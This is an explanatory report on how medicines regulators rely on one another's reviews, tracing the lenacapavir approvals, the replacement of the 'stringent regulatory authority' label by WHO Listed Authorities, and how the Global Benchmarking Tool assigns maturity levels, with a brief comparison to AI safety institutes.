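# From stringent regulatory authorities to WHO Listed Authorities: testing whether a reviewer is competent, in medicines and in AI

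## What does it mean for one regulator to rely on another's review?

A medicines regulatory authority is the public body, or set of bodies, that decides whether companies may sell a medicine in a country and oversees the medicine afterwards. People who take medicines can rarely judge their quality for themselves. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, starts from this fact in its guidance, *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products*.

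Reviewing a new medicine takes chemists, toxicologists, physicians and statisticians, and many countries have too few of them. Their authorities therefore give weight to reviews from elsewhere, a practice that regulators call reliance. Somebody has to decide which authorities deserve it, and for years that decision was usually based on the label "stringent regulatory authority", which depended on ties to one international body of regulators and drug companies. WHO is replacing that label with "WHO Listed Authority", which an authority earns through an assessment of its system and its performance. A similar problem is now arising in AI, where some governments test advanced models for dangers and others have to decide whose tests to believe.

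### One medicine from application to approval

Lenacapavir is an HIV drug that doctors and nurses inject under the skin every six months. The European Union (EU) authorised it in 2022 to treat HIV that resists other drugs. On 31 January 2025 its maker, Gilead, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews medicines for the EU, for permission to market it to prevent infection.

An application comes with a dossier. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report Yeytuo* (2025) (Yeytuo is the drug's EU brand name) covers the three scientific parts of Gilead's dossier in turn. The quality data describe the product, including the structure of the active substance, the ingredients of the tablets and the injection, the vials and bottles, and the certificates for the needles in the pack. Laboratory and animal studies assess toxicity, cancer risk and harm to reproduction. Trials in people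 have to show how the body handles the drug, how well it works and what side effects it has.

Two lead reviewers, one from the Swedish regulator and one from the Dutch, delivered their first assessments on 22 April, and a reviewer from the EMA's drug safety committee added another a week later. On 20 May the committee for human medicines sent Gilead a list of questions. The company took a month to answer, the lead reviewers assessed the answers, and on 24 July the committee recommended approval. The European Commission then grants the formal authorisation. *Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir* (Kristyanto, González-Tomé and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include EMA staff and both lead reviewers, reports that the EMA allowed 120 days for the review instead of the standard 210.

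An assessment report records what reviewers examined and why they reached their conclusion. This one is 206 pages long. Much of it restates the company's submission, and the passages most useful to another regulator are those where the reviewers disagreed with the company.

The largest disagreement concerned the main result of both trials. Gilead had compared infections among people on lenacapavir with a "background" rate, an estimate of how often HIV would have occurred without the drug, which was about 2.4 infections per 100 people per year. Gilead estimated this rate from everyone it screened for the trials, using blood tests that identify recent infections. But only people who tested negative could enter the trials, so the comparison assumed that they would catch HIV at the same rate as the whole screened group had, including those already infected. The reviewers called this assumption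 untenable. Those already infected may well have been at higher risk, in which case the background rate was too high and the drug looked better than it was.

They removed the comparison from the official product information and based their conclusion on a secondary one, between lenacapavir and Truvada, a daily pill already used for prevention. In the first trial, in young women, none of the 2,134 participants on lenacapavir caught HIV, against 16 of 1,068 on Truvada. In the second, in men and gender-diverse people, 2 of 2,179 on lenacapavir caught it, against 9 of 1,086 on Truvada. Gilead had asked to market the drug "to prevent" sexually acquired HIV in adults and adolescents above a certain weight, but the committee narrowed the claim to reducing the risk, for people at increased risk, in combination with safer sex.

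Reviewers work from documents and depend on inspectors to check whether the documents match what happens in factories, animal laboratories and trial clinics. For lenacapavir, the EMA required no inspection of any of the three. But under the heading for factories, the reviewers noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected a Gilead site in California in February 2025, and that the file contained a screenshot of the entry in the FDA's database. Even the EMA, one of the world's best-equipped regulators, seems to have been willing to use the FDA's work.

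Approval also left questions that only wider use can answer. More than 4,300 trial participants had received the drug, but reviewers had at most about a year of follow-up for most of them. Over a third still had lumps or hardened skin at the injection site when observation ended. Data on pregnancy fell short of European Medicines Agency (EMA) guidelines. Gilead therefore has to file periodic safety reports, keep a risk management plan up to date and collect more pregnancy outcomes. The EMA has also asked for a study of how people use the drug outside trials. This monitoring can correct an approval that rested on too little data if somebody in each country collects and reads the side-effect reports.

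### Reliance and who answers for it

The EMA took nearly six months to review lenacapavir. Zambia's regulator approved the same drug on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe's followed after 18, according to allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time* (2025), a press release that quotes a WHO official. Both used the collaborative registration procedure, a WHO scheme through which national authorities in 69 participating countries receive assessment and inspection reports under confidentiality agreements.

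In its guidance on good reliance practices, WHO (2021) defines reliance as when an authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments performed by another" authority or trusted institution when making its own decision. The relying authority stays independent, responsible and accountable. WHO distinguishes reliance from recognition, in which one authority accepts another's decision without further assessment. Recognition is more formal and usually involves binding legal provisions.

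How much work remains for the relying authority varies. It must always verify that the product has the same composition, strength, manufacturing process and suppliers of the active substance, because a review of one factory's tablets is no evidence about another's. It may also check whether the conclusion holds locally. A medicine that keeps well in a Dutch pharmacy may degrade in a hotter climate, and patients elsewhere may have other illnesses or take other drugs alongside it. A more thorough authority uses the foreign report to make a shortened assessment of the data. In the most involved arrangement, several authorities assess an application together.

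Lenacapavir had some of this last kind. Gilead had also sought an opinion from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) on an identical product for countries outside the EU (EMA, *Lenacapavir Gilead (lenacapavir)*, 2025). Kristyanto and colleagues report that experts from WHO and eight national regulators, including those of Zambia and Zimbabwe, contributed to the discussions. The 12 and 18 days therefore understate the work the two authorities put in, and are a poor guide to how fast a regulator could responsibly act on a report it had never seen. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, which also took part, received its own application in March and registered the drug on 27 October (SAHPRA, 2025).

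An authority may rely on another because it has the expertise but too few people to meet the demand, or because it lacks the expertise altogether. WHO (2021) describes both reasons in its policy on listed authorities, which it has since revised. An authority with its own statisticians can read the EMA's argument about the background rate, see that it is sound, and form a view of the EMA in the process. One with no statistician can read the same argument but is much less able to tell whether it is sound. It has to judge the reviewer by other signs, so a label from a third party is most useful to it.

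Neither reason shifts the responsibility. If the EMA misses a danger, Zambia's regulator still answers to Zambians for letting the drug in. WHO therefore expects relying authorities to keep competent staff who can apply foreign findings to local conditions, and to continue the work no foreign reviewer can do for them, such as following up side effects among their own patients. It also wants them to have the full reasoning behind the foreign assessment. Regulators' published reports leave out commercially confidential material, and WHO counts lack of access to complete assessments as a major barrier to reliance.

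### Who needs a list of trusted regulators

Small authorities are the most obvious users of other regulators' reviews. WHO advises every authority that practises reliance to publish which regulators it relies on and its criteria for choosing them, and it accepts an outside assessment, such as its own listing, as one way to qualify them. WHO estimated in 2025 that two in three of its member states' regulatory authorities lacked a stable, well-functioning system, meaning they were below level 3 on its four-level maturity scale. In its revised policy, WHO uses this figure to argue for relying on trusted authorities while the others build up their systems. Many of the authorities that most need foreign reviews are probably also badly placed to vet the reviewers themselves.

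WHO also relies on other regulators' reviews in prequalification, its own assessment of products, which United Nations agencies and many countries consult when they buy medicines. It prequalified lenacapavir on 6 October 2025, 36 days after accepting the application, by a shortened route that started from the EMA's opinion, according to WHO's *First lenacapavirs prequalified* (2025). WHO's assessors still did some checking, and in September they asked the company for more quality data on the injection before they were satisfied. Prequalification can save national regulators a good deal of work. It removed the need for time-consuming inspections when Zimbabwe approved two earlier HIV-prevention products, according to aidsmap's *Zimbabwe shows how to make new HIV prevention products available quickly*.

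Large buyers also rely on regulators' reviews. The Global Fund, which pays for the prevention and treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries, does not review the kind of dossier that Gilead sent to the EMA. It needs a rule that its purchasers can apply. Ravelo (2022), in *WHO's new scheme to globally recognize regulatory authorities*, described a rule that required a product to have either WHO prequalification or the approval of a stringent regulatory authority. The Asian Development Bank used the same test as one condition for money from its $9 billion fund for COVID-19 vaccines. Which regulators are on the list can therefore determine whether a manufacturer may compete for a market.

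Users of this kind can end up relying on one another. Eswatini imported lenacapavir under an authorisation that its health ministry granted because a stringent regulatory authority had approved the drug and WHO had prequalified it, according to a notice from the University of Liverpool. Prequalification had itself started from the EMA's opinion, so a mistake by the EMA's reviewers about the trials could have affected both the approval and the prequalification. WHO recommends that authorities rely on the original assessment, but it allows for cases where they rely on a decision that was itself based on reliance.

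### Three things a label might certify

When WHO or anyone else calls a regulator trustworthy, the claim could have any of three meanings, and each calls for different evidence.

Relying on another regulator's review could mean trusting that the institution is well designed. Such an authority has a legal mandate, enough staff, written procedures, protection from the companies it regulates and a way of catching its own errors. The EMA, for example, assigns two lead reviewers, holds a formal round of questions and publishes its report. Outsiders can check for these features by reading documents and interviewing staff.

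Relying on another regulator's review could mean trusting that its reviewers are competent, so that they would usually find a serious flaw in a dossier. Procedures make this more likely but cannot guarantee it, since an authority may require a statistical review of every trial and employ a weak statistician to write it. To judge competence, an assessor has to examine the reviewers' work or set them a task whose correct answer is already known. The EMA's handling of the background rate is a small piece of evidence that its reviewers are competent. The FDA's review of the same drug also lists the reliability of that estimate among the key issues, so reviewers at both agencies identified the same weak point.

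It could also mean that a particular review is right, and lenacapavir's benefits outweigh its harms for the people who will take it. Someone could test that by reviewing the whole dossier again, which is the work reliance is supposed to save, or by waiting to see what happens to patients.

A regulator can reach the right decision through a poor review. One that had accepted Gilead's background rate without question would still have approved lenacapavir, and the approval would have looked just as good from outside, because the drug also beat Truvada. Competent reviewers, meanwhile, can approve a drug with a harm too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand people. Agreement between two regulators' decisions is therefore weaker evidence of competence than agreement between their reasons.

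Zambia's regulator and the Global Fund most want to know whether the review they have in hand is right. But a label applies to an authority, so it covers reviews that the people who assessed the authority have never read, including some not yet written. At best, the label can certify the institution and the competence of its reviewers, and users must infer that the next review will probably be sound. That inference is safer the more the assessors learned about the reviewers' competence, as opposed to the authority's structure and procedures.

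### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Its staff may try to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, or whether it keeps to the limits its developer has set. Several governments, including the United Kingdom's, have set up such bodies. The work requires scarce specialists, a lot of computing power and access to models that companies may give to few outsiders. A state without these has to rely on what the developer or another state's institute says a model can do. If it turns to the institute, it is in much the same position as a small medicines regulator considering a foreign assessment report. It needs to know whether the institute is well set up, whether its testers are competent and whether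 this evaluation of this model is right. It will also have to answer to its own public for its decision.

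## Where did the label "stringent regulatory authority" come from, and why did WHO drop it?

The label began in a purchasing rule. In October 2002, during its first year, the Global Fund had to decide which medicines countries could buy with its money. For products with published quality standards, the Fund left checks to each country's usual procedures. Other products came from one or a few makers and had no public standard for a laboratory to test them against. The Global Fund's *Measures Related to Procurement and Supply Management* (2002) let countries buy such a product if it had passed a WHO-led pilot project, the forerunner of prequalification, or if a "stringent regulatory authority" (SRA) had authorised it for use in that authority's own country. Until the end of 2004, approval by the buying country's own regulator was also enough.

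The Fund's board defined the new term in one bracketed sentence, as a regulator in one of 28 countries that belonged to PIC/S, the ICH or both. PIC/S is an association of the inspectorates that check medicine factories. In the ICH, now called the International Council for Harmonisation, regulators and drug companies agree technical requirements for medicines. WHO traces use of the concept to 2003 and the first published definition to 2008, but the board's decision is older. The Global Fund (2023) dates it to 2002.

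The ICH started in 1990 as a series of meetings between regulators and industry associations from Europe, the United States and Japan. According to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, each regulator and each association had two representatives on the steering committee. The drug industry's international federation housed the secretariat in its Geneva head office and at first paid for it. The members agreed, among other things, on a common format for the dossiers companies submit. A regulator in the ICH had therefore helped to decide what companies must show, which is a fair sign that it understood the requirements.

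### Who qualified

In November 2008 the Global Fund's board approved the *Quality Assurance Policy for Pharmaceutical Products* (2008), which took effect in July 2009 and replaced the 2002 rules. The new definition left out PIC/S. A regulator now qualified if it was an ICH member or observer, or if it had a legally binding mutual recognition agreement with a member, meaning a treaty in which each side accepts some of the other's regulatory work. The Stop TB Partnership's *List of countries considered as Stringent Regulatory Authorities* names the 35 countries that met this definition when it took effect.

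| Tie to the ICH | Countries |
|---|---|
| Member | United States, Japan and the EU's 27 member states at the time. Fifteen had joined the EU by 1995: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Twelve had joined in 2004 or 2007: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia |
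| Observer | Canada and Switzerland |
| Mutual recognition agreement with a member | Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |

The Global Fund's (2010) restatement of the definition also named WHO among the ICH observers, so the list of regulators included an organisation that licenses no medicines. The Fund also accepted three special procedures for medicines meant only for use outside the ICH countries. These were an EMA opinion, the kind Gilead later sought for lenacapavir, a Canadian scheme, and the FDA's "tentative approval", which the United States used for HIV drugs in its own aid programme. A manufacturer could therefore get a stringent regulator's approval without selling the product in a rich country.

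Other buyers took up the label. *How the concept of WHO-listed authorities will change international procurement policies* (Macé, Rägo and Ravinetto, 2022) reports that the United Nations Development Programme and most other international organisations that buy or fund medicines relied on it, along with prequalification. Some national purchasing bodies favoured SRA-approved products in their tenders. WHO also wrote the label into its own procedures, including a 2014 guideline that lets manufacturers submit SRA-approved medicines for prequalification by a shorter route.

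### The reform that broke the definition

On 23 October 2015 the ICH relaunched itself as a legal association and invited regulators from around the world to join those from Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada and Switzerland, according to *ICH announces organisational changes*. Any eligible body could apply to become a member or observer. The assembly's admission decisions took effect the same day it made them, as slides from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) explain.

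Applicants came quickly. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the ICH admitted the regulators of India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea as observers at its Lisbon meeting the following June. It also admitted non-regulators, such as the Biotechnology Innovation Organisation, a trade association. China's regulator joined in 2017, according to *Harmonizing health*.

Read literally, the old definition would have classed India's regulator as stringent on the day it became an ICH observer, and medicines it had already approved would have become eligible for Global Fund money. The ICH wanted wider participation in its work on technical requirements, and its assembly had no reason to ask whether an applicant's reviews were good enough for a purchaser in Zambia to rely on.

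In response, WHO's *Clarification with Respect to a Stringent Regulatory Organization* (2016) kept the three kinds of tie but counted only those that existed before 23 October 2015. A WHO expert committee adopted the same cut-off in its interim definition in 2017, and the Global Fund followed in June 2018.

The cut-off kept newcomers from acquiring the label by joining the ICH, but it also meant that the label did not reflect later changes in a regulator's competence. A regulator that was outside in October 2015 could not qualify later, even if it doubled its staff, joined the ICH and applied every one of its guidelines. The definition also had no provision for removing a regulator, even one that lost half its reviewers. The United Kingdom's regulator stayed on the list after the country left the EU, although it then took on reviews that it had previously shared with other European regulators.

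### How well the objections hold up

Khadem Broojerdi, Salvati and colleagues (2024) bring together the main complaints about the old label in *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework*. They work in the WHO department that runs the label's replacement, so they had a stake, but anyone can check most of the complaints against the definition and the list of countries.

One complaint is that other regulators had no way to gain the label. That was true after October 2015. Before then, a country could gain it indirectly by joining the EU, as Bulgaria and Romania did in 2007, or its regulator could find an ICH member willing to sign a mutual recognition agreement. These routes involved some scrutiny, since new EU members have to adopt the EU's medicines law and treaty partners usually examine each other's systems first. But they depended on geography and diplomacy, and a good regulator in Ghana or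 Brazil could not apply for the label directly.

The list was also concentrated in rich countries. Of the 35 countries, 31 were European and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. None was in Africa or Latin America. Macé and colleagues think the label may have caused frustration by suggesting that a regulator had to be in the industrialised north to count as stringent, however well it performed. They call this impression inaccurate, but it was close to the truth. Wealth alone was not enough to get a country onto the list, because membership also depended on political ties. Singapore and South Korea were left out, while Bulgaria and Romania, with much lower incomes, were included. South Korea's exclusion looks especially hard to defend, because WHO had assessed its regulator and listed it under the new scheme by April 2024, when Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues finished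 their interviews.

The location of the stringent regulators affected supply. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* points out that more and more generic medicines were getting their first approval from regulators not classed as stringent, such as those of India and China. Their makers could still go through prequalification or the FDA's tentative approval, but that meant a further review. In November 2009, four months after the new rules took effect, the Global Fund's board acknowledged in the *Quality Assurance Policy for Pharmaceutical Products* (2009) that it was hard to find sources of some essential, long-established treatments that met the rules. It widened the range of products that an independent panel could consider as exceptions. The label was only part of the problem, since those products had not passed prequalification either.

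Critics also objected to using a single label for every function and every type of product. Liechtenstein, with fewer than 40,000 people at the time, had the same standing as the FDA. Australia qualified through its agreement with the EU, which covers factory inspections and certificates for batches of medicine. That agreement is a stronger reason to trust Australia's inspectors than to trust its reviews of clinical trials. The objection about products is overstated, because buyers did distinguish between types of product. For diagnostic tests, the Global Fund used a different list, also based on membership, of the regulators of the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia, which had founded an international group on medical devices. For vaccines, WHO had its own criteria for recognising regulators that performed well.

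The most serious of these complaints is that no assessment was published, and it is valid. Nobody had assessed the regulators for this purpose, so there was nothing to publish. Macé and colleagues say that the concept was grounded in adequate staff, money and infrastructure and in robust, transparent procedures. The definition required none of these, though they are plausible assumptions about most of the regulators on the list. Purchasers could learn from the label that a regulator had a certain tie to the ICH, but they had to infer from this that it was well run and its reviewers competent. Some regulators published reports on individual medicines, as the EMA did for lenacapavir, but these helped only purchasers who could judge them.

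The last complaint is that the ICH had no mandate to assess regulators. This is a criticism of the Global Fund and WHO, which treated ICH membership as a sign that a regulator was stringent, though the ICH itself had not. Their choice was more uncomfortable because companies also had seats in the ICH. Critics had objected to industry representatives chairing committees that set regulatory standards, and in 2012 the ICH limited the role of chair to regulators. The missing mandate did little practical harm as long as the membership hardly changed. It became a pressing problem in 2015, when new admissions to the ICH threatened to determine whose approvals the Global Fund would accept.

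ICH membership may still have been a useful sign. After China's regulator joined, companies waited less time between applying for approval in the United States or the EU and applying in China. *Harmonizing health* cautions that joining may not have been the cause, because regulators that join are often making other reforms at the same time. China's regulator had also begun to accept foreign trial data and had shortened some of its reviews. Even if membership itself improves nothing, such a correlation is of some use to someone choosing a regulator to rely on, but it is much weaker evidence than an examination of the regulator's work.

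### The case for the old label

Buyers had good reason to use the label. It cost them almost nothing because they needed no assessors or visits, which suited buyers like the Global Fund, which describes itself as a "non-technical agency". The list of trusted countries fitted on a page. The purchaser had to check that a stringent regulator had authorised the medicine, and the supplier had to prove that the product on offer was essentially the same, including the factory and the specifications.

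A real assessment takes far more work. Regulators seeking the new listing told Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues that they had set up task forces of dedicated staff, some with members from outside the agency. A participant from one listed authority said the main difficulty was finding the best person in the agency to answer each question and produce the documents.

Stringent regulators also had long experience with products used in developing countries. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports that they were the first to review almost all new drugs, and most vaccines, used there. WHO estimates that about 10% of medicines in low- and middle-income countries are of poor quality, which Macé and colleagues attribute partly to weak oversight by under-resourced regulators. They support replacing the label but consider buyers' reliance on it, together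 with prequalification, "fully justified" by the need to avoid preventable harm.

This is a strong argument for trusting the FDA and the EMA, which have reviewed many new drugs in public view. It is weaker for the smallest regulators on the list, which had the same label but no comparable record. It also does not help in judging regulators outside the list, because buyers who never accept a regulator's approvals learn little about how its decisions turn out.

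### Replacing it

WHO began benchmarking the regulation of vaccines in 1997 and of medicines in 2001, before the Global Fund adopted its definition. Its main aim was to help countries improve. In 2014 WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, passed resolution 67.20 on strengthening regulatory systems. It called on WHO to gather evidence of how regulatory systems perform, support plans to develop them and give governments technical help. These requests gave WHO a mandate to evaluate regulators, which the ICH had never had, although, as WHO summarises them, they did not concern the SRA label. In 2016 WHO began using a single Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT) for medicines and vaccines.

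Regulators themselves pushed against the label. More than 360 delegates from regulatory authorities met in Cape Town at the end of 2016. In WHO's *17th International Conference of Drug Regulatory Authorities* (2016), they recommended that WHO consider moving away from the term "stringent" and be more open about the outcome of its own benchmarking. WHO's assessments could replace a membership list only if the people relying on them could see the results.

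In August 2017 WHO invited comments on a new definition that would give a "more transparent, robust and equitable measure of regulatory performance". The Pink Sheet's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reported that the European association of research-based drug companies, whose members mostly dealt with regulators already classed as stringent, said a review "makes sense". WHO's expert committee on pharmaceutical preparations then recommended replacing the label. The committee had in mind regulators "on a list", and the name "WHO Listed Authority" (WLA) came later.

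For a time, it looked as if existing SRAs would become WHO-listed without being tested. GaBI Online's *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool Revision VI includes ‘Listed Authorities’* reported from a conference in March 2019 that all of them would count as WHO-listed, and that other regulators would join them after an assessment.

WHO published a concept note in May 2019. *WHO Outlines Process to Designate Regulators as WHO-Listed Authorities* (Brennan, 2019) describes the note's two proposed grades of listing, one for regulators at level 3 on the GBT's maturity scale and one for those at level 4, which means an advanced system that keeps improving. Each listing would state the functions and product types it covered, which addressed the complaint about a single label for everything. WHO planned to start a pilot in early 2020.

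That timetable changed during the consultations. In September 2019, representatives of 27 member states and various other organisations met in Geneva and agreed that WHO would take until at least 2021 to publish a list (WHO, 2020). They also agreed that neither SRAs nor any other group of trusted regulators would transfer to it automatically, though WHO would consider their records when deciding how much evaluation they needed. A listing would cover a stated scope "without reference to maturity level".

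The draft policy of December 2019 made level 3 a condition for applying, as RAPS's *WHO Drafts Policy on Designating Regulators as Listed Authorities* (2020) reported. An applicant would still have to pass a separate evaluation of its performance. Some commenters wanted to admit only regulators at level 4, but WHO refused, saying that applicants at either level would have to prove their performance anyway. The final scheme has one kind of listing. To get it, a regulator must reach level 3 overall, meet the relevant level 4 requirements for the functions and products it wants covered, and pass a performance evaluation.

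WHO made the change because benchmarking is a limited test of performance. It conceded in 2020 that the GBT mainly assesses how well an authority is set up, and that assessors lacked the time during benchmarking to evaluate fully whether the authority performs consistently. A participant from WHO's headquarters told Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues in an interview that the tool was for building capacity and had never been meant for assessing performance or guiding purchases. The concept note's wording could easily have led a buyer to read "level 3" or "level 4" on a listing as a grade for the quality of a regulator's reviews.

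Thirty organisations submitted 241 comments on the draft, more than a third of them about the principles for running the scheme. WHO had added a rule that a regulator could not be listed for work in which it relied on others, and some member states complained that this contradicted WHO's own promotion of reliance. The revised policy allows a listed authority to rely on others in a targeted way, but not to rely on them fully instead of doing the work itself. Without a limit like this, a regulator could earn a reputation for good reviews by adopting the EMA's. WHO also turned down a request to require a common legal framework for groups of countries that want to be listed as one regional system, because only the EU would have met that condition and WHO wanted to leave room for African regulators that cooperate under separate national laws.

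The expert committee adopted the definition of a WLA in 2020. WHO published the policy in July 2021 and launched the scheme on 31 March 2022, with interim instructions for operating it and evaluating performance (WHO, 2022). On that day no regulator, including the FDA, held the new status. Devex reported that 56 countries were on a transitional list and had until 31 March 2027 to complete the evaluation.

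The new label could not affect what buyers bought until they changed their own rules. In November 2023 the Global Fund's staff warned its board that, under the existing policy, countries could not use its money for medicines approved by newly listed authorities that were not already SRAs. The Fund has since added approval by a WLA to its criteria. It still accepts approval by an SRA, defined by ties to the ICH before 23 October 2015.

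## How does the Global Benchmarking Tool give a regulator its maturity level?

Before WHO will list a regulator, the country's regulatory system must reach level 3 on the Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT), which rates systems from 1 to 4. Assessors score the system against up to 268 requirements, and software converts the scores into a level by a fixed rule. WHO (2023) explains the rule and the assessment visits in its manual for the tool.

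At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system. At level 2, the system is still developing and only partly performs the essential functions. At level 3, it is stable, well-functioning and integrated, and at level 4, it is advanced and keeps improving. WHO wants countries to reach at least level 3 but accepts that some poorer countries cannot realistically do so in every function. It advises them to concentrate on the most valuable work, such as registering products and monitoring the market, and to rely heavily on stronger authorities for the rest.

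Vaccines from countries at maturity level 1 or 2 are not eligible for prequalification, according to WHO slides from 2022, so a manufacturer's access to United Nations buyers depends partly on its home country's level.

### Nine parts and 268 requirements

WHO benchmarks a country's whole regulatory system, including its laws, institutions and resources, because several bodies often share the work. A national laboratory may test medicines while a separate centre collects reports of side effects.

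For medicines and vaccines, the tool has nine parts. One covers the system as a whole, including its legal basis, governance and funding. The other eight cover particular functions, from overseeing clinical trials to releasing batches of vaccine. An authority that wants to use another's reviews will care most about marketing authorisation, the function in which reviewers assess a product and decide whether a company may sell it.

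Each part contains indicators, and each indicator contains sub-indicators, the individual requirements that assessors score. WHO has assigned every sub-indicator to one of the four levels. Reddy (2023), an official at India's regulator, gives the general order in *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool*, a training course. Laws and regulations come first, then guidelines, processes and resources, and finally signs of continuous improvement, such as performance indicators and computerised procedures. Reddy and WHO's slides give the same number of sub-indicators for each part:

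| Part of the tool | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulatory system | 4 | 7 | 27 | 22 | 60 |
| Marketing authorisation | 6 | 2 | 23 | 4 | 35 |
| Vigilance (monitoring side effects) | 5 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 26 |
| Market surveillance and control | 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 27 |
| Licensing of establishments | 2 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 19 |
| Inspection | 3 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 26 |
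| Laboratory testing | 2 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 28 |
| Oversight of clinical trials | 2 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 30 |
| Release of vaccine batches | 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
| All parts | 28 | 32 | 151 | 57 | 268 |

The bottom row adds up the figures above it. Both sets of slides instead give totals of 152 and 56 for levels 3 and 4, which do not match their own rows. With either set of totals, more than half of the requirements belong to level 3, so the step from level 2 to level 3 is by far the largest.

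WHO also sorts the indicators into nine categories that cut across the parts:

- legal provisions, regulations and guidelines
- organisation and governance
- policy and strategic planning
- leadership and crisis management
- transparency, accountability and communication
- quality and risk management
- the regulatory process
- resources
- monitoring of progress and impact

With these, WHO can examine one theme, such as resources, in every function at once.

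WHO does not assess every country against all 268 requirements. *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 assessment of Tanzania, which covered medicines and imported vaccines. WHO left out the 17 requirements on releasing vaccine batches and used the other 251. Tanzania became the first country in Africa with a confirmed level 3. WHO also leaves out the requirements on factory inspections if a country makes no medical products and relies on other authorities to inspect plants abroad. Two countries with the same level may therefore have met different sets of requirements.

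### One requirement in detail

Each sub-indicator has a fact sheet that explains to assessors what to look for, which documents to request and how to score the result. WHO's manual reproduces the sheet for RS02.04, which requires a regulator to be independent of researchers, manufacturers, distributors, wholesalers and whoever buys medicines for the state. This sub-indicator belongs to level 2 and applies to every type of product.

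The requirement addresses a conflict that used to exist in some countries, where the regulator made vaccines itself and so judged its own products. The fact sheet also covers less obvious conflicts. A regulator must not let a manufacturer's laboratory carry out official quality tests, and its decision-making bodies should not include experts from institutions with an interest in selling the product. If the health ministry buys the country's medicines, the regulator needs documents showing that it makes decisions independently of the purchasing office.

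Assessors ask for an organisational chart of the whole system, another of the regulator, and the documents that define each body's mission and functions. They use these to work out whether the regulator's duties include research, manufacture or distribution, and whether anyone involved in those activities ranks above the regulator.

They then choose one of four scores. "Implemented" means documents show the regulator to be independent. "Partially implemented" means the country has taken some steps to establish independence but has not yet achieved it. "Ongoing implementation" means there is no evidence of independence, although the country has taken demonstrable steps towards it. "Not implemented" means there is no evidence of independence at all.

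Two careful assessors could plausibly score the same regulator differently, because the two middle scores differ very little and the fact sheet departs from the manual's general definitions. Under those definitions, "partially implemented" describes a requirement that is fully in place but too new to have a track record.

The listed documents are good evidence of a regulator's structure. An organisational chart, for example, can show that the regulator and a state vaccine factory report to the same director. WHO's stated aim is independence "consistently over time", but all three kinds of document describe how the system is supposed to work. They would not show that the director regularly gives in to pressure from the country's largest drug company. Interviews might uncover such pressure if staff are willing to talk about it.

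### From scores to a level

Each score has a numerical value: 0 for "not implemented", 0.25 for "ongoing", 0.75 for "partially implemented" and 1 for "implemented". To find the level of a function, however, WHO counts how many requirements have each score:

| Level of the function | Fully implemented | Partial or ongoing | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | No limit | No limit |
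| 2 | At least 95% of requirements at levels 1 and 2 | Up to 5% of them | None |
| 3 | All at levels 1 and 2, and at least 90% at level 3 | Up to 10% of those at level 3 | None |
| 4 | All at levels 1 to 3, and at least 80% at level 4 | Up to 20% of those at level 4 | None |

Under this rule, a requirement that scores 0.25 uses up as much of the allowance as one that scores 0.75. No function can fall below level 1, so a country that has done nothing gets the same grade as one that has started.

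Marketing authorisation, for example, has six requirements at level 1 and two at level 2. Five per cent of eight is 0.4, and WHO rounds an allowance of less than one up to one. A regulator can therefore reach level 2 in this part with seven requirements complete and one partial or ongoing. It cannot do this in every part, because the 5% limit also applies to all nine parts combined. Together they have 60 requirements at levels 1 and 2, so no more than three can be incomplete.

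To reach level 3, the regulator has to complete these eight requirements and 90% of the 23 at level 3. The remaining 10% is 2.3 requirements. WHO's manual has no general rule for rounding numbers above one, but one of its examples rounds 2.2 down to two. On that basis, the regulator has to complete 21 of the 23 and must at least have started the other two. For the whole system to be at level 3, the regulator also needs a plan to finish the remaining work within a year. To reach level 4, it has to complete all 31 lower-level requirements and three of the four at level 4, and must have started the fourth.

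Suppose a regulator has completed 29 of the 31 marketing authorisation requirements up to level 3, including all eight basic ones, and has begun the other two. Its marketing authorisation is at level 3. If it had not begun one of those two, its marketing authorisation would be at level 2.

If a requirement does not apply to a country, assessors can score it "not applicable" and reduce the total number of requirements by one. If three of the 23 level 3 requirements did not apply, the regulator would need 18 of the remaining 20. Assessors have to justify this score, and most fact sheets do not allow it. The fact sheet on independence rules it out for every country.

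WHO's second worked example, on the national regulatory system, contains an error. The system has 27 requirements at level 3 and 22 at level 4, and the example gives 10% of the level 3 requirements as 2.2, which is 10% of the level 4 requirements. The correct figure is 2.7. A country may still leave two level 3 requirements incomplete, as WHO concludes, but it is unclear from the manual whether 2.7 could be rounded up to allow three. Assessors do not have to decide this themselves, because the software calculates the level.

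The whole system then gets the level of the weakest function that WHO benchmarked. Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues explain that a country at level 3 in every function but one, and at level 2 in that one, is at level 2 overall. The rule can produce odd results in extreme cases. If a country fully meets 267 of the 268 requirements and has done nothing about the last, it is at level 2 if the missing one is a level 3 requirement for monitoring side effects, but at level 1 if it is one of the eight basic requirements for the same function.

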